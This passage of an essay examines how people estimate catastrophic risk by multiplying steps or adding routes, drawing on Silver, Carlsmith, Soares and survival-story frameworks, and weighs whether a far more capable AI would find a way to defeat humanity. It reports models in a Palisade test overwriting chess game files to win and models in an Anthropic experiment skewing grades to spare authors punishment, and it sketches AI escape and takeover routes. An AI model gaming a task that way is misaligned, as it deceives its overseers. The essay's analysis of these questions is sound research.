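| Behind | 4 |
| Not yet testable | 9 |

The compiler also noticed that some risks were arriving before the capabilities that were supposed to produce them. This is an error in the order of events, so stretching the timeline wouldn't correct it as it would an error in speed.

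In the Manifold prediction market *Which "AI 2027" predictions will be right by Late 2026?*, traders at one point gave a 70 percent chance to the scenario's prediction that OpenBrain would have $45 billion in revenue in 2026. They gave 48 percent to AI being able to do everything a computer science degree teaches, and 9 percent to China nationalizing its AI research. The market runs until the end of December 2026. Revenue at the leading AI companies has been higher than the scenario predicted. The February grade covers only 2025, so it may understate progress after the rapid advances of 2026. The scenario's main event is set in 2027, so nobody can grade it yet.

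Taken as a single story, AI 2027 was already wrong by February 2026, as Yudkowsky's warning would suggest. If 53 predictions were independent and each had a 90 percent chance of being right, all of them would come true about 1 time in 270. These predictions aren't independent, because a shortage of computing power would delay many of them at once, so the chance is higher than that but still small.

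The errors do little to refute the broader claim that AI will soon automate its own development and then far surpass people, because that could happen a year or two later or in a different order. The correct predictions also do little to support the claim if its critics would have made them too. For example, someone who expects a profitable AI industry but no superintelligence would also have predicted high revenue. Fully automated programming by early 2027 would be much better evidence, because fewer skeptics expected it.

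The detail did make it possible to calculate that progress was running at 65 percent of the forecast's predicted pace, which a vague forecast like "AI will change everything soon" would not have allowed. Tversky and Kahneman point out that predicting inflation of 6 to 9 percent can be more useful than predicting 3 to 12 percent, even though the wider range is more likely to be right.

### When a story is evidence

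Tversky and Kahneman think scenarios can stimulate the imagination, show that an outcome is feasible, or set bounds on its probability. A single scenario sets only a lower bound. If an analyst has good reason to give one story a 2 percent chance, the harm it ends in has at least a 2 percent chance.

To show that an outcome is feasible, the writer has to explain how each step leads to the next, which often reveals steps nobody had noticed. In a story about chlorine reaching a shopping center, the writer has to decide which way the wind is blowing, how long the leak lasts, and why nobody closes the valve. An engineer can then check each of these details. The engineer might find that the tank chills and stops the release after 19 minutes, which would rule out a story that needs an hour-long leak.

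A coherent story that nobody has checked is much weaker evidence of a danger than one that has passed a check, because a skilled writer can produce a coherent story for almost any outcome. Suppose a writer could produce one for 95 percent of real dangers and 90 percent of imaginary ones. A reader who gave a danger a 10 percent chance before reading its story should raise that estimate only to about 10.5 percent. Suppose engineers then check every step, and 95 percent of the stories about real dangers pass but only 20 percent of those about imaginary ones do. If the story passes, the reader's estimate should rise to about 35 percent. In this invented example, the checking provides most of the evidence.

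Reassuring stories need the same scrutiny. Tversky and Kahneman warn that scenarios make an outcome that follows from a series of likely steps, such as a plan succeeding, seem more likely than an equally probable outcome that can happen in many unlikely ways, such as a plan failing. An operator's account of a normal refill, in which the driver connects the hose, the valve holds and the alarm works, is easier to picture than the many small faults that could each spoil the refill, so it can make the shed seem safer than it is.

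## Multiplying steps and adding routes

Most accidents need several things to go wrong, and most can also happen in several ways. Multiplying the probabilities of everything that has to go wrong gives a small number, while adding the probabilities of the different ways it could happen gives a large one. In a fault tree these are the AND gate and the OR gate, and a good tree usually needs both, but arguments about danger often include only one.

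Suppose chlorine reaches the shed's neighbors if a hose splits (a 10 percent chance in a given year), the staff fail to stop the leak (30 percent) and the wind blows toward the houses (50 percent). The chance of all three is 1.5 percent. But if there are ten independent routes, each this likely, the chance that at least one happens is 14 percent.

With six independent events, the two calculations give these results:

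| Probability of each event | All six happen | At least one happens |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.0001% | 47% |
| 20% | 0.006% | 74% |
| 50% | 1.6% | 98.4% |
| 80% | 26% | 99.99% |

A person who is unsure about six claims might give each a 50 percent probability. The harm then looks very unlikely if it requires all six and almost certain if any one is enough. This difference comes almost entirely from how someone arranged the claims rather than from what the person knows about them.

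### Six stages of doom

In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver's article, "Trump's Six Stages of Doom", listed six stages, from the crowded early months through the first state votes to collecting delegates and winning at the party convention. He gave Trump a 50 percent chance of getting through each. Multiplying the six chances gives 1 in 64, or about 2 percent. Yudkowsky discusses this forecast in the post that named the multiple-stage fallacy.

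Trump won the nomination, and Silver later wrote that "we basically got the Republican race wrong", according to Business Insider's *NATE SILVER*. But events with a 2 percent chance happen 1 time in 50, so the win alone doesn't show that the method was bad. Silver also wasn't unusually pessimistic about Trump's chances. Gizmodo reports that on a podcast that month, a Buzzfeed journalist put them at 0 percent and one of Silver's colleagues put them at minus 10.

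Forecasts from partway through the race are better evidence. By March 2016, Trump had passed four of the stages. Silver's numbers implied a 25 percent chance (0.5 × 0.5) that he would pass the remaining two, while prediction markets put his chance at 74 percent.

Yudkowsky describes several errors that lead to estimates like this, including multiplying unconditional probabilities. The fifth number should be Trump's chance of collecting enough delegates *if* he has already survived the early votes, which is higher than it looked in August 2015. One reason, according to Princeton Election Consortium's *Did data journalism lose*, is that by January 2016 Trump had lasted long enough for the party's nomination rules to tilt the race toward him.

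Even people who know they should use conditional probabilities tend to change their minds too little when they only imagine that a candidate has passed the earlier stages. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 10 percent chance that Trump is a strong candidate, with a 90 percent chance of passing each stage, and a 90 percent chance that he is a weak one, with a 40 percent chance of passing each stage. Trump's chance of passing the first stage is then 45 percent. If the forecaster uses 45 percent for all six stages, he will estimate Trump's chance of winning the nomination at 0.8 percent.

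But a candidate who has passed four stages is probably strong. Once Trump has passed four, the chance that he is strong rises from 10 to 74 percent, and his chance of passing the last two is 64 percent, compared with 20 percent under the forecaster's shortcut. The correct probability of passing all six stages is 5.7 percent, about seven times the shortcut's figure.

People also forget that an event can happen without going through every listed stage. Trump collected enough delegates to avoid a fight at the convention, so Silver's last stage hardly mattered.

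Finally, people tend to choose numbers near the middle of the scale. Someone without a firm opinion could as easily say 80 percent as 50 percent, but six stages at 80 percent multiply to 26 percent, about 17 times the result at 50 percent. Very high probabilities sound overconfident, but a likely event split into many steps requires them. If an event has a 90 percent chance and someone splits it into 24 steps, the steps must average about 99.6 percent. Estimating each step at 95 percent, which sounds more modest, lowers the estimate for the event to 29 percent. Yudkowsky adds that a motivated skeptic will be tempted to list more stages.

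### Is it really a fallacy?

Multiplying the stages' probabilities is valid even when the stages depend on one another, as long as each probability is conditional on all the earlier stages. Mistakes come from using the wrong probabilities or from treating the listed stages as the only way the outcome can happen.

The example Yudkowsky criticized most harshly was a post by Jeff Kaufman about cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them. Kaufman had broken success into many steps, and Yudkowsky called the result "absolutely ridiculous and egregious". In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (Kaufman, 2016), Kaufman replies that his probabilities were conditional, as a footnote had explained. For example, he thought it unlikely that simulating his brain would cost too much, because a society that had gotten that far would probably have cheap and powerful computers. He also saw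 no serious alternative to the route he had described, and he had wanted cryonics to work. He conceded that his first version had too many "other" categories, which together gave a 75 percent chance of failure.

A commenter on Yudkowsky's post pointed out a remaining problem. Kaufman's numbers implied about a 3 percent chance that the freezing and storage would go well. If both went well, it might be because cryonics had become big and successful, which would also improve the odds of most later steps. Looking for explanations like this across about 30 separate estimates is very hard.

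Kaufman thinks the method is usually a good one because it forces people to think through the steps. He gives the example of companies estimating how many people who see an offer will buy. An online shop can count the visitors who put something in the basket, and then count how many of those pay. These percentages are automatically conditional, because the shop only counts people who reached the previous step. But a forecaster assessing Trump doesn't have hundreds of similar past cases to count, and so has to imagine each condition.

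Another commenter recalled that the best forecasters in a large prediction tournament used the method all the time, which is a reason not to call the method as a whole a fallacy. Silver's and Kaufman's estimates are only two cases, and Yudkowsky chose both as bad examples, so they provide little evidence of how often the method fails.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Joseph Carlsmith, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, applied the method to AI in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He asked how likely it was that, by 2070, AI systems would seek power and cause an existential catastrophe as a result. By existential catastrophe he means the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He considered systems that make plans, understand how having power would help them, and outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as research or strategy.

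In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI, gave his own quick probability estimate for each premise, assuming that the earlier premises were true.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at a feasible cost | 65% | 85% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 100% |
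| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 90% |
| Some systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 95% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 95% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% |
| All six | 5% | 69% |

Carlsmith discusses the objections to this method. He calls his estimate a lower bound because power-seeking AI could cause a catastrophe without all six premises being true. He says he would add a percentage point or two for this. His low and high guesses for the premises gave results ranging from about 1 to about 40 percent. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent.

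AI progress since 2021 has made the first premise much more likely. Carlsmith's other probabilities are already conditional on that premise, so being certain of it would only raise his original estimate from 5 percent to 8. The speed of the progress could matter more, because he had counted "50 years" as a long time to learn how to make such systems safe.

Soares worries that the form of the argument produced the low number, because anyone who tries to look reasonably uncertain about *n* steps will end up near 1 in 2ⁿ. That is about 1.5 percent for six premises and 12.5 percent for three. Carlsmith also got about 5 percent from a version with three premises, which Soares notes is close to the middle of that range. This is weak evidence of a fallacy, since the probabilities Carlsmith gave his premises varied from 40 to 95 percent and going from six premises to three barely changed his answer.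 But the agreement between his two versions is also weak evidence against a fallacy, because he deliberately made them consistent.

Soares got 77 percent with three premises and 69 percent with six, a drop he attributes to the fallacy. The number of premises therefore accounts for 8 points, while he and Carlsmith disagree by more than 60. Most of their disagreement is about the third and fifth premises. If Carlsmith adopted Soares's numbers for just those two, his estimate would rise from 5 percent to 27 percent.

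On the fifth premise, Soares argued that few AI systems would be able to do a trillion dollars of damage but not to kill everyone. If that is right, the fourth premise makes the fifth much more likely. Carlsmith replied that he was sympathetic and had been thinking about raising his estimate. They disagreed more about whether a smaller disaster would lead people to act in time. Soares cited the world's response to COVID-19, while Carlsmith cited the response to nuclear accidents such as Three Mile Island.

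In 2023, a group of superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction, gave probabilities for the same six premises. Multiplying their median answers gives about 0.2 percent, but they put the overall probability at 1 percent. Part of this gap may arise because multiplying medians doesn't generally give the median of everyone's results. The rest could be the effect that worried Soares. The same six premises led to answers from 0.2 to 69 percent, so the choice of premises doesn't by itself determine the result.

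### Many routes to ruin

A common form of objection to a detailed AI takeover story is that every added detail makes it less likely. Kaj Sotala responds to this in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*. In the usual story, a research group builds a superintelligent AI, which escapes and takes over the world. Sotala argues that focusing on this one story makes people miss the alternatives, and he lists some for each part of it.

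An AI might not need to escape, because its owners could release it to beat their competitors, for ethical reasons or because they trust it. It could also stay officially confined while advising a company whose managers no longer dare to ignore its advice. It doesn't need to be better than people at everything if it is good enough at biological warfare, cyberwarfare or manipulation. Sotala combines such options into sample scenarios. In one, companies and governments gradually hand over decisions to AI until they depend on it. In another, many weak AIs each attack early in case a rival acts first.

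Sotala's summary table has two levels of strategic advantage, nine sources of capability, nine ways for an AI to gain autonomy, and either one AI or several. This makes 2 × 9 × 9 × 2 = 324 combinations, even without the different points at which an AI might turn against people. The number of combinations doesn't measure the risk, since splitting each entry in one category into two would double it. The scenarios also end in different harms, including catastrophes that kill ten million people, so adding up the probabilities of all the routes doesn't give the chance of human extinction.

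Soares (2022), in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, argues that there is a more than 90 percent chance that misaligned AI will ruin humanity's future within our lifetimes. People had told him that this seemed to require a long series of unlikely events. He replies that survival requires such a series. The state of the world has to allow a safe way to use artificial general intelligence (AGI), researchers have to make the AI safe, and the organization that builds it has to act well. He divides each of these conditions into several more.

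"Ruin is disjunctive" and "survival is conjunctive" are the same claim. If survival requires A and B and C, then ruin follows if A or B or C fails. Any chain of requirements for one outcome is therefore also a list of routes to the opposite outcome. Carlsmith multiplies the steps to catastrophe, while Soares multiplies the steps to survival.

### Routes that stand or fall together

Adding routes has its own version of the multiple-stage fallacy. Ten routes at 10 percent each sound like a cautious estimate, but the total depends on how much they overlap:

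| How the ten routes are related | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|
| No two can happen together | 100% |
| Independent | 65% |
| Half of each route's probability comes from one shared cause | 45% |
| Either all happen or none does | 10% |

A shared cause makes it more likely that every step in a chain happens, and less likely that at least one of several routes leads to failure. Someone who ignores shared causes will therefore underestimate a risk described as a chain and overestimate one described as a set of routes.

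Max Harms, another researcher at MIRI, gives an example in which estimating steps too casually makes AI look *more* dangerous. Suppose humanity has to survive superintelligence in 2026, then in 2027, and so on for a hundred years. If a 99 percent chance of survival feels right for each year, the chance of disaster over the century comes to 63 percent. But a world that has lived safely with superintelligence for 67 years has probably solved the problem, so its chance of surviving 2093 should be much closer to 100 percent.

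Soares raised this objection against his own list. He granted that its conditions are correlated, mainly through the world's general incompetence, and again cited the response to COVID-19 as evidence. He accepted that adding more problems to the list can't push the chance of survival below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's future competence. This is a fair answer, but it makes the length of the list much less important. If competence decides most of the entries, a list of fifteen problems doesn't give fifteen separate reasons to expect ruin, and a critic needs to examine the one claim about competence.

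A commenter on his post noticed that the list also leaves out the premise that an early hostile AI would defeat humanity. If nearly all the routes to ruin depend on this premise, halving its probability would nearly halve the total probability of ruin, however many routes there are.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) puts shared steps and separate routes into one formula:

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

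Here p₁ is the probability that transformative AI arrives and p₂ the probability that it then takes over. A takeover can lead to extinction or permanent disempowerment by two routes, with probabilities p₃ and, if the first route doesn't happen, p₄. If the four values are 80, 50, 30 and 30 percent, the first route contributes 12 percent and the second 8.4 percent, for a total of about 20 percent. Adding more routes after the takeover could not raise the total above 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 percent. The claim that a capable AI would find some way to succeed can raise the later probabilities, but not p₁.

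### Survival stories

The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, start from the ways humanity could survive and ask how likely each is. They describe four:

- technical plateau: scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful
- cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make it so
- alignment: extremely powerful AI has goals that keep it from destroying humanity
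- oversight: people can reliably detect and disable AI that has the goal of destroying humanity

Humanity is destroyed only if all four stories fail. Each probability below is the chance that a story succeeds if the ones to its left have failed.

| Invented forecaster | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
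| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 22% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 48% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 66% |

Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge that their approach puts the burden of proof on skeptics, who have to explain how humanity will survive. This can greatly change the estimated risk. A reader who distrusts speculation might give any unproven claim about the future a 10 percent chance of being true. Applying the same skepticism to both arguments, that reader would put the chance of catastrophe at one in a million using Carlsmith's six premises and 66 percent using the four survival stories.

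Neither default is neutral. Someone who rejects a story about destruction expects something to prevent it, and it is reasonable to ask what. But asking for a survival story also assumes that an extremely powerful AI will destroy humanity unless one of four things stops it. Cappelen and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that AI's goals are likely to conflict with ours, because resources are scarce and people will try to control AI. Anyone who doubts that argument has a reason to reject the framework before estimating any of the four numbers.

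The three philosophers conclude that only unreasonable confidence could rule out a significant risk. The confidence required depends on what counts as significant. If the four stories are equally likely to succeed, keeping the chance of destruction below 5 percent requires each to have about a 53 percent chance of success, which is not extreme. Keeping it below 1 percent requires about 68 percent, and below 1 in 1,000 about 82 percent. These figures are demanding for the later stories because, as the philosophers point out, an AI already in conflict with people would also be harder to oversee.

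The risk estimate also depends on the number of stories. If the moderate optimist added a fifth story with a 50 percent chance, the risk would fall from 6 to 3 percent. The paper mentions other possibilities, such as several hostile AIs keeping one another in check, but treats them as unlikely or as special cases of the four.

In a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Soares, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog used five similar ways out. The review gives them a 10, 70, 70, 60 and 20 percent chance of working, which leaves a 2.6 percent chance of catastrophe. Bentham's Bulldog defends the estimate by saying each number assumes the earlier ways out have failed. Harms answers that saying so doesn't guarantee that someone has really imagined a world where they failed. He also lists routes outside the chain, including people using an obedient AI to do something terrible.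 Bentham's Bulldog had separately given misuse 8 percent, about three times the figure for the whole chain.

### Testing a decomposition

Anyone who meets a number built from steps or routes can check it without being an expert on the subject.

It helps to ask of each step whether the harm could still happen without it. Suppose a step has a 50 percent chance of happening, and the harm has a 20 percent chance if the step happens and a 10 percent chance if it doesn't. Multiplying along the chain gives 10 percent, but the total is 15 percent because harm without the step adds 5 points. Carlsmith made this correction when he added a percentage point or two for scenarios outside his premises.

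A forecaster can check whether the probabilities are conditional by looking at a late step and asking what would explain the earlier ones having come true. Carlsmith suggests making that explanation a premise of its own, such as "Trump is a really effective campaigner". The forecaster then estimates the later steps once with the explanation and once without it, as in the calculation with the strong and weak candidates. Having different people estimate short and long versions of the chain also helps. If adding steps keeps lowering the answer, people are probably avoiding high probabilities.

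A useful check on routes is whether a single fact would open or close several of them at once. The same check applies to layers of protection. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) examines whether different AI safety techniques would fail for the same reasons.

The last check is to build another argument, starting from the opposite outcome. Reversing the same premises doesn't help. When Carlsmith did this, he got a 95 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe, which followed necessarily from his 5 percent chance of catastrophe. Soares recommends a separate chain of conditions for survival. In his example, humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare (50 percent), a fairly easy technical problem (75 percent) and a competent research culture (60 percent), which together give a 22.5 percent chance of survival. He didn't endorse these numbers, but each sounds as moderate as Carlsmith's.

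A 5 percent chance of catastrophe and a 22.5 percent chance of survival leave 72.5 percent unaccounted for, so at least one chain must be wrong or incomplete. Carlsmith answered that humanity might survive even if not all three conditions held. If it survived in 30 percent of those cases, and always survived when all three held, its chance of survival would be about 46 percent. The two chains would still disagree, and the next step would be to examine how humanity might survive with less than 20 years to prepare.

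## The argument that a capable system will find a way

Carlsmith estimated the chance of catastrophe by listing the steps that would lead to it, and Soares argued that catastrophe is likely by listing the conditions for survival. An argument from capability rests only on the claim that a system far more capable than people would find some way to defeat them, so it requires neither list.

### The premises

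The argument has four premises:

1. The system is much better than its opponents at reaching goals.
2. The situation allows so many possible actions that some winning ones are unforeseen.
3. The system's goals conflict with ours.
4. Our defenses do not close every route.

If all four premises are true, a route to the harm exists, and the system is able and motivated to find it. The argument depends heavily on the premise about defenses, which already states that some route is open. People usually support this premise by arguing that so many actions are possible that defenders are unlikely to have closed every route.

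AISafety.info, an introductory website, gives a short version of the argument. Humans have power over chimpanzees because we are smarter, and a superintelligent AI could have power over us for the same reason. The site adds that this kind of reasoning only matters if there is a large and complex space of strategies to search. According to the site, the real world has such a space. Its list of ways an AI might gain power includes earning money, persuading people, breaking into computers and developing weapons, and ends with "Do things we've never thought of at all."

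A calculation with invented numbers shows how the premises work together. Suppose each route has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being open, independently of the others. A person who can examine 10 routes has about a 1 percent chance of finding an open one, while a system that can examine 5,000 has a 99.3 percent chance. If no route is open, neither can find one.

This assumes that the system can examine routes unnoticed, for example by thinking them through. Suppose it has to try each one, and each failed attempt has a 1 in 100 chance of getting it permanently shut down. Its chance of success falls to about 9 percent, however many routes it could have tried. Defenders who can't close every route can therefore protect themselves by noticing failed attempts.

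The premise about goals needs its own argument, and Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reconstruct the usual one in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. It is hard to specify exactly what we want an AI to do, so the AI may end up with a goal we didn't intend. Almost any goal is easier to reach if the AI keeps running and has more resources. The AI would therefore tend to resist attempts to correct it or turn it off.

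Changing Lanes' *Book Review* objects that Yudkowsky and Soares never establish that a capable AI must come to want things. But the same review describes an Anthropic experiment that suggests AIs may be starting to. Models were asked to grade transcripts. When they were told that a negative grade would get the author "punished", about 74 percent of their grades were positive, compared with only 3 percent when a positive grade would bring the punishment. The models apparently cared about the consequences of their answers, or at least behaved as if they did. This made the grades useless, but sparing people from punishment is hardly a hostile goal.

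### Predicting the winner but not the moves

People often explain the argument with chess. In *Belief in Intelligence* (Read the Sequences), Yudkowsky imagines a game between Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, and an ordinary grandmaster. Yudkowsky plays too poorly to predict either player's moves and would make the same guess for both. But he can predict that Kasparov will win, and if Kasparov lost, that would be evidence against his being the better player.

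His other example is a friend who drives him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. He can't predict a single turn, but he can predict where the car will end up. To predict the destination, he has to know that the friend wants him to catch the flight, plans well enough to get there and knows the city. He must also assume that a road to the airport is open, because even a better driver couldn't get there if a flood had closed every bridge.

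Chess ratings turn predictions like this into numbers. If the opponent's rating is D points higher, a player's expected score per game is:

1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

The blogger titotal, in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess*, gives the top human player, Magnus Carlsen, a rating of 2853 and the chess program Stockfish 14 a rating of 3549. By the Elo formula, which uses only the ratings and no information about moves, Carlsen should score about 1.8 points in 100 games against Stockfish, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½.

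Chess ratings, however, come from the results of many games played under the same rules. There is no comparable record of contests between humanity and a superintelligent AI. Chess shows that someone can reasonably predict a winner without predicting the moves, but we can't use it to estimate how likely an AI would be to win.

### When skill is not enough

In tic-tac-toe, any careful player can force a draw, so Kasparov can't expect to beat a child who knows how. Chess is probably also a draw with perfect play. In correspondence chess, where players have days to think and can use chess programs, about 98 percent of games in many tournaments end in draws (Nickel, 2025, *Not all draws are the same*).

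Yet Carlsen would lose to Stockfish, because a person can't reliably find the drawing moves during a game. A defense therefore does little good if the defenders can't find it in time. Correspondence players find these moves because they use programs about as strong as their opponents'. In a conflict with a hostile AI, people might similarly find a defense with the help of an equally capable AI that they could trust.

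A large enough handicap can also cancel out an advantage in skill. Titotal is an amateur, with a rating of 1200 for fast games on the chess website Lichess, and played Stockfish with some of its pieces removed:

| Removed from Stockfish's side | titotal's chance of winning |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 in 1.3 million (calculated from ratings) |
| A rook | about 2% |
| Two bishops | about 50% |
| The queen | about 90% |

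Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, compared humanity fighting an advanced AI to an amateur playing a grandmaster. As titotal points out, an amateur with an extra queen can win. Similarly, if people discovered a hostile AI early, they might have all the world's armies on their side while the AI still depended on humans for electricity. A commenter replied that a superintelligent AI wouldn't let people find out about the conflict until it was sure of winning.

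Later games make the handicap look less decisive. In early 2026, a version of the program Leela played without its queen against opponents who gave up a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that it scored over 86 percent in about 300 very fast games against strong players. With slightly more time per game, only the elite grandmaster Jeffery Xiong finished ahead of it, by 20 to 14. Another version plays without a queen and without compensation. The grandmaster Kaufman, in *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators*, cites a spring 2025 survey in which a human needed a Lichess rating of about 2767 to break even with this version when it played White. That is more than 1,500 points above titotal's rating.

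One likely reason is that Stockfish's calculations assume the opponent will find the best reply, so it rates a position without a queen as hopeless. Leela's handicap versions create positions that people tend to misplay, such as blocked ones where progress is hard. Kaufman, who ran the 2026 challenge, is also sure that Leela would do noticeably worse with each extra minute per game. A material advantage is therefore worth less to people who must decide quickly against an opponent that exploits their weaknesses. Neither experiment shows what advantage in a conflict with AI would be comparable to an extra queen.

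Physics or missing information limits how well any system can do on some problems. Kasparov can't predict a fair coin toss any better than a beginner can. Nielsen's *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023) describes three barriers to discovery that a superintelligent AI would still face. Some problems may be too hard even for it. Others require resources, such as the huge accelerator that physicists needed to find the Higgs boson. Many also require experiments, because the answer depends on accidents of history. For example, nobody could deduce from the laws of physics alone that human bodies use DNA.

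Thinking can achieve a lot where people already have accurate theories. Researchers discovered public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange secret messages over an open line, largely by thinking about existing ideas. Nielsen wrote that a superintelligence in 1800 couldn't have worked out how to make nuclear weapons just by thinking. The writer Gwern Branwen replied that nobody could explain what powered the sun, and that this was enough to suggest huge explosions were possible. Getting from that suspicion to a bomb would still have taken many experiments.

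A capable opponent may also find a way to win outside the rules of the game. Fortune (2025) describes a test in which Palisade Research, an AI safety group, told several AI models to beat Stockfish at chess and gave them access to the computer running the game. Some models overwrote the game's files or used Stockfish to choose their own moves. OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek's R1 did this readily, while other models did so only when prompted. Someone who analyzed only the chessboard would have missed these methods.

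### Ability and power

AI systems are much better at some tasks than others, so "more capable than people" may not describe any single quantity. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* replies that a system can win despite obvious gaps in its abilities. Stockfish misjudges some rare positions that a beginner can understand, but it still beats every human.

apriiori's *as if chess moves could ever have an objective quality* (2025) quotes a story in which a character describes chess skill as many small arrows that mostly point the same way. A player may be better than an opponent at a certain kind of endgame and still lose nearly every match. This description works well for chess because most games require similar skills, but abilities differ far more between fields. An AI could be superb at mathematics and still judge poorly whom to bribe. Defenders may also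 be able to steer the contest toward the AI's weaknesses, as titotal did in chess by trading pieces until the position was simple.

Another objection is that intelligence isn't the same as power. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish a system's capability from its power to change the world around it. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), written with Rishi Bommasani, they call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but argue that its effects will depend more on how fast people and organizations change. So they can accept much of the premise about capability and still doubt the conclusion.

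Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, gives examples of what could prevent a brilliant AI from taking over. Laboratories could tighten their security, and cheap AI models could check the messages of more capable ones for signs of a plot. By the time a superintelligence appeared, there might also be billions of other competent AI agents that didn't want it to take over. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people wouldn't know how to keep those agents on humanity's side, and that the agents could work together against humans.

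Intelligence can also be used to gain power. AISafety.info mentions Satoshi Nakamoto, the unidentified inventor of Bitcoin, who made billions without having to appear in person. People also sometimes hand power over voluntarily. *ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025) cites trading algorithms and the Soviet Dead Hand system, which was meant to launch nuclear missiles automatically if the country's leaders were killed. So the objection doesn't rule out a takeover, but it shows that the outcome depends partly on what people let AI systems control.

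Luck also limits what intelligence can achieve. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, Barak and Edelman reject the idea that AI will take over the world by playing "3-dimensional chess". Suppose an expert wins 55 percent of games in which chance plays a large part. The expert will win a match of 101 games about 84 percent of the time, but a single game is close to a coin toss. Luck therefore matters much more to an AI that has to stake everything on one plan than to one that can build up money and influence through thousands of small transactions.

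### Can institutions adapt?

Nielsen thinks the best skeptical response is that people will deal with dangers as they appear. Governments can control laboratory equipment, the police can watch dangerous groups, and less dangerous AI systems can help. Countries responded this way when they agreed to protect the ozone layer, and institutions have handled the early problems of thousands of other inventions.

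Nielsen replies that this works only if AI improves slowly enough for institutions to keep up. Admiral William Leahy, a senior American commander in the Second World War, said that the atomic bomb would never go off. He had taught physics and chemistry and knew the navy's weapons well. His mistake shows that experts can miss a sudden change, though we can't tell from one example how often they do.

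Some accounts of AI risk describe "gradual disempowerment", in which people lose influence over the economy, culture and government slowly rather than suddenly, as AI takes over more of the work. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, examines two such accounts from 2025, one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and one by Jan Kulveit and colleagues. Both describe feedback that makes the problem worse, such as one weakened institution weakening another. Jedlička objects that they leave out feedback in the other direction, including organized opposition, so the society they describe slides toward disaster with little resistance.

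Jedlička wants such accounts to specify social mechanisms, meaning recurring processes that explain how people and institutions respond to a technology. One is the self-fulfilling prophecy. If customers believe that a bank will fail, they withdraw their money, which can make even a sound bank fail. People may likewise react to what they expect AI to do long before it happens.

This is a reasonable demand, but it applies to optimists too. Someone who says institutions will adapt also needs to explain who will notice the problem, who can act and why they will act in time. Some of Jedlička's mechanisms could also increase the danger, for example if people grow attached to AI systems or become locked into using them. Jedlička concludes that more futures are plausible than the gradual accounts allow, and that fear of advanced AI could itself cause serious disruption.

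### "Then name one scenario"

Skeptics often ask for a specific example of how AI could cause a catastrophe. Nielsen quotes an investor who complained that "doomers" never convincingly describe how things will go wrong. Nielsen's 2023 notes give three reasons why a convincing description is hard to provide, which he calls persuasion paradoxes.

The first is that a fully convincing recipe would be dangerous. Working instructions for a cheap antimatter bomb would prove that anyone could build one, but would also enable them to do so. Even filling in a few missing steps could help someone who wanted to cause harm.

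The second is that a strong enough warning may prevent what it predicts. If physicists in the 1940s had shown convincingly that a nuclear explosion would set the atmosphere on fire, governments would have been much less likely to build the bomb. If they hadn't built it, later generations might have thought the physicists had exaggerated.

The third is that a route people can describe in detail doesn't take superhuman intelligence to find. A human author can't show what a much smarter planner would come up with, just as a beginner can't come up with the moves of Carlsen's best game.

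Nielsen thinks these paradoxes make it harder to argue for either side. If someone warned of a meteor strike but couldn't describe one in detail, that would be a good reason to doubt the warning. With AI, the lack of a detailed scenario is weaker evidence of safety. Suppose a reader thinks a danger has a 10 percent chance of being real, and experts haven't published a sound scenario for it. If experts would publish one for 80 percent of real dangers and for no imaginary ones, the reader should lower the estimate to about 2 percent. If caution and difficulty mean that they would publish one for only 5 percent of real dangers, the estimate should fall only to about 9.5 percent.

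The lack of a scenario never raises the estimate above 10 percent, though. The paradoxes explain why a piece of evidence is missing, but they don't replace it, since someone who warns of an imaginary danger can also say that the details are too dangerous to share or too clever for us to understand.

They also leave more room for detail than they may seem to. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology*, recalls that Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein took detailed claims about nuclear weapons to President Roosevelt, including which materials could sustain a chain reaction. They could do this privately and without knowing how to build a finished bomb. People can also describe plans they couldn't carry out. Breaking into 10,000 companies on the same afternoon is easy to imagine, but it would take more skilled hackers than any group has.

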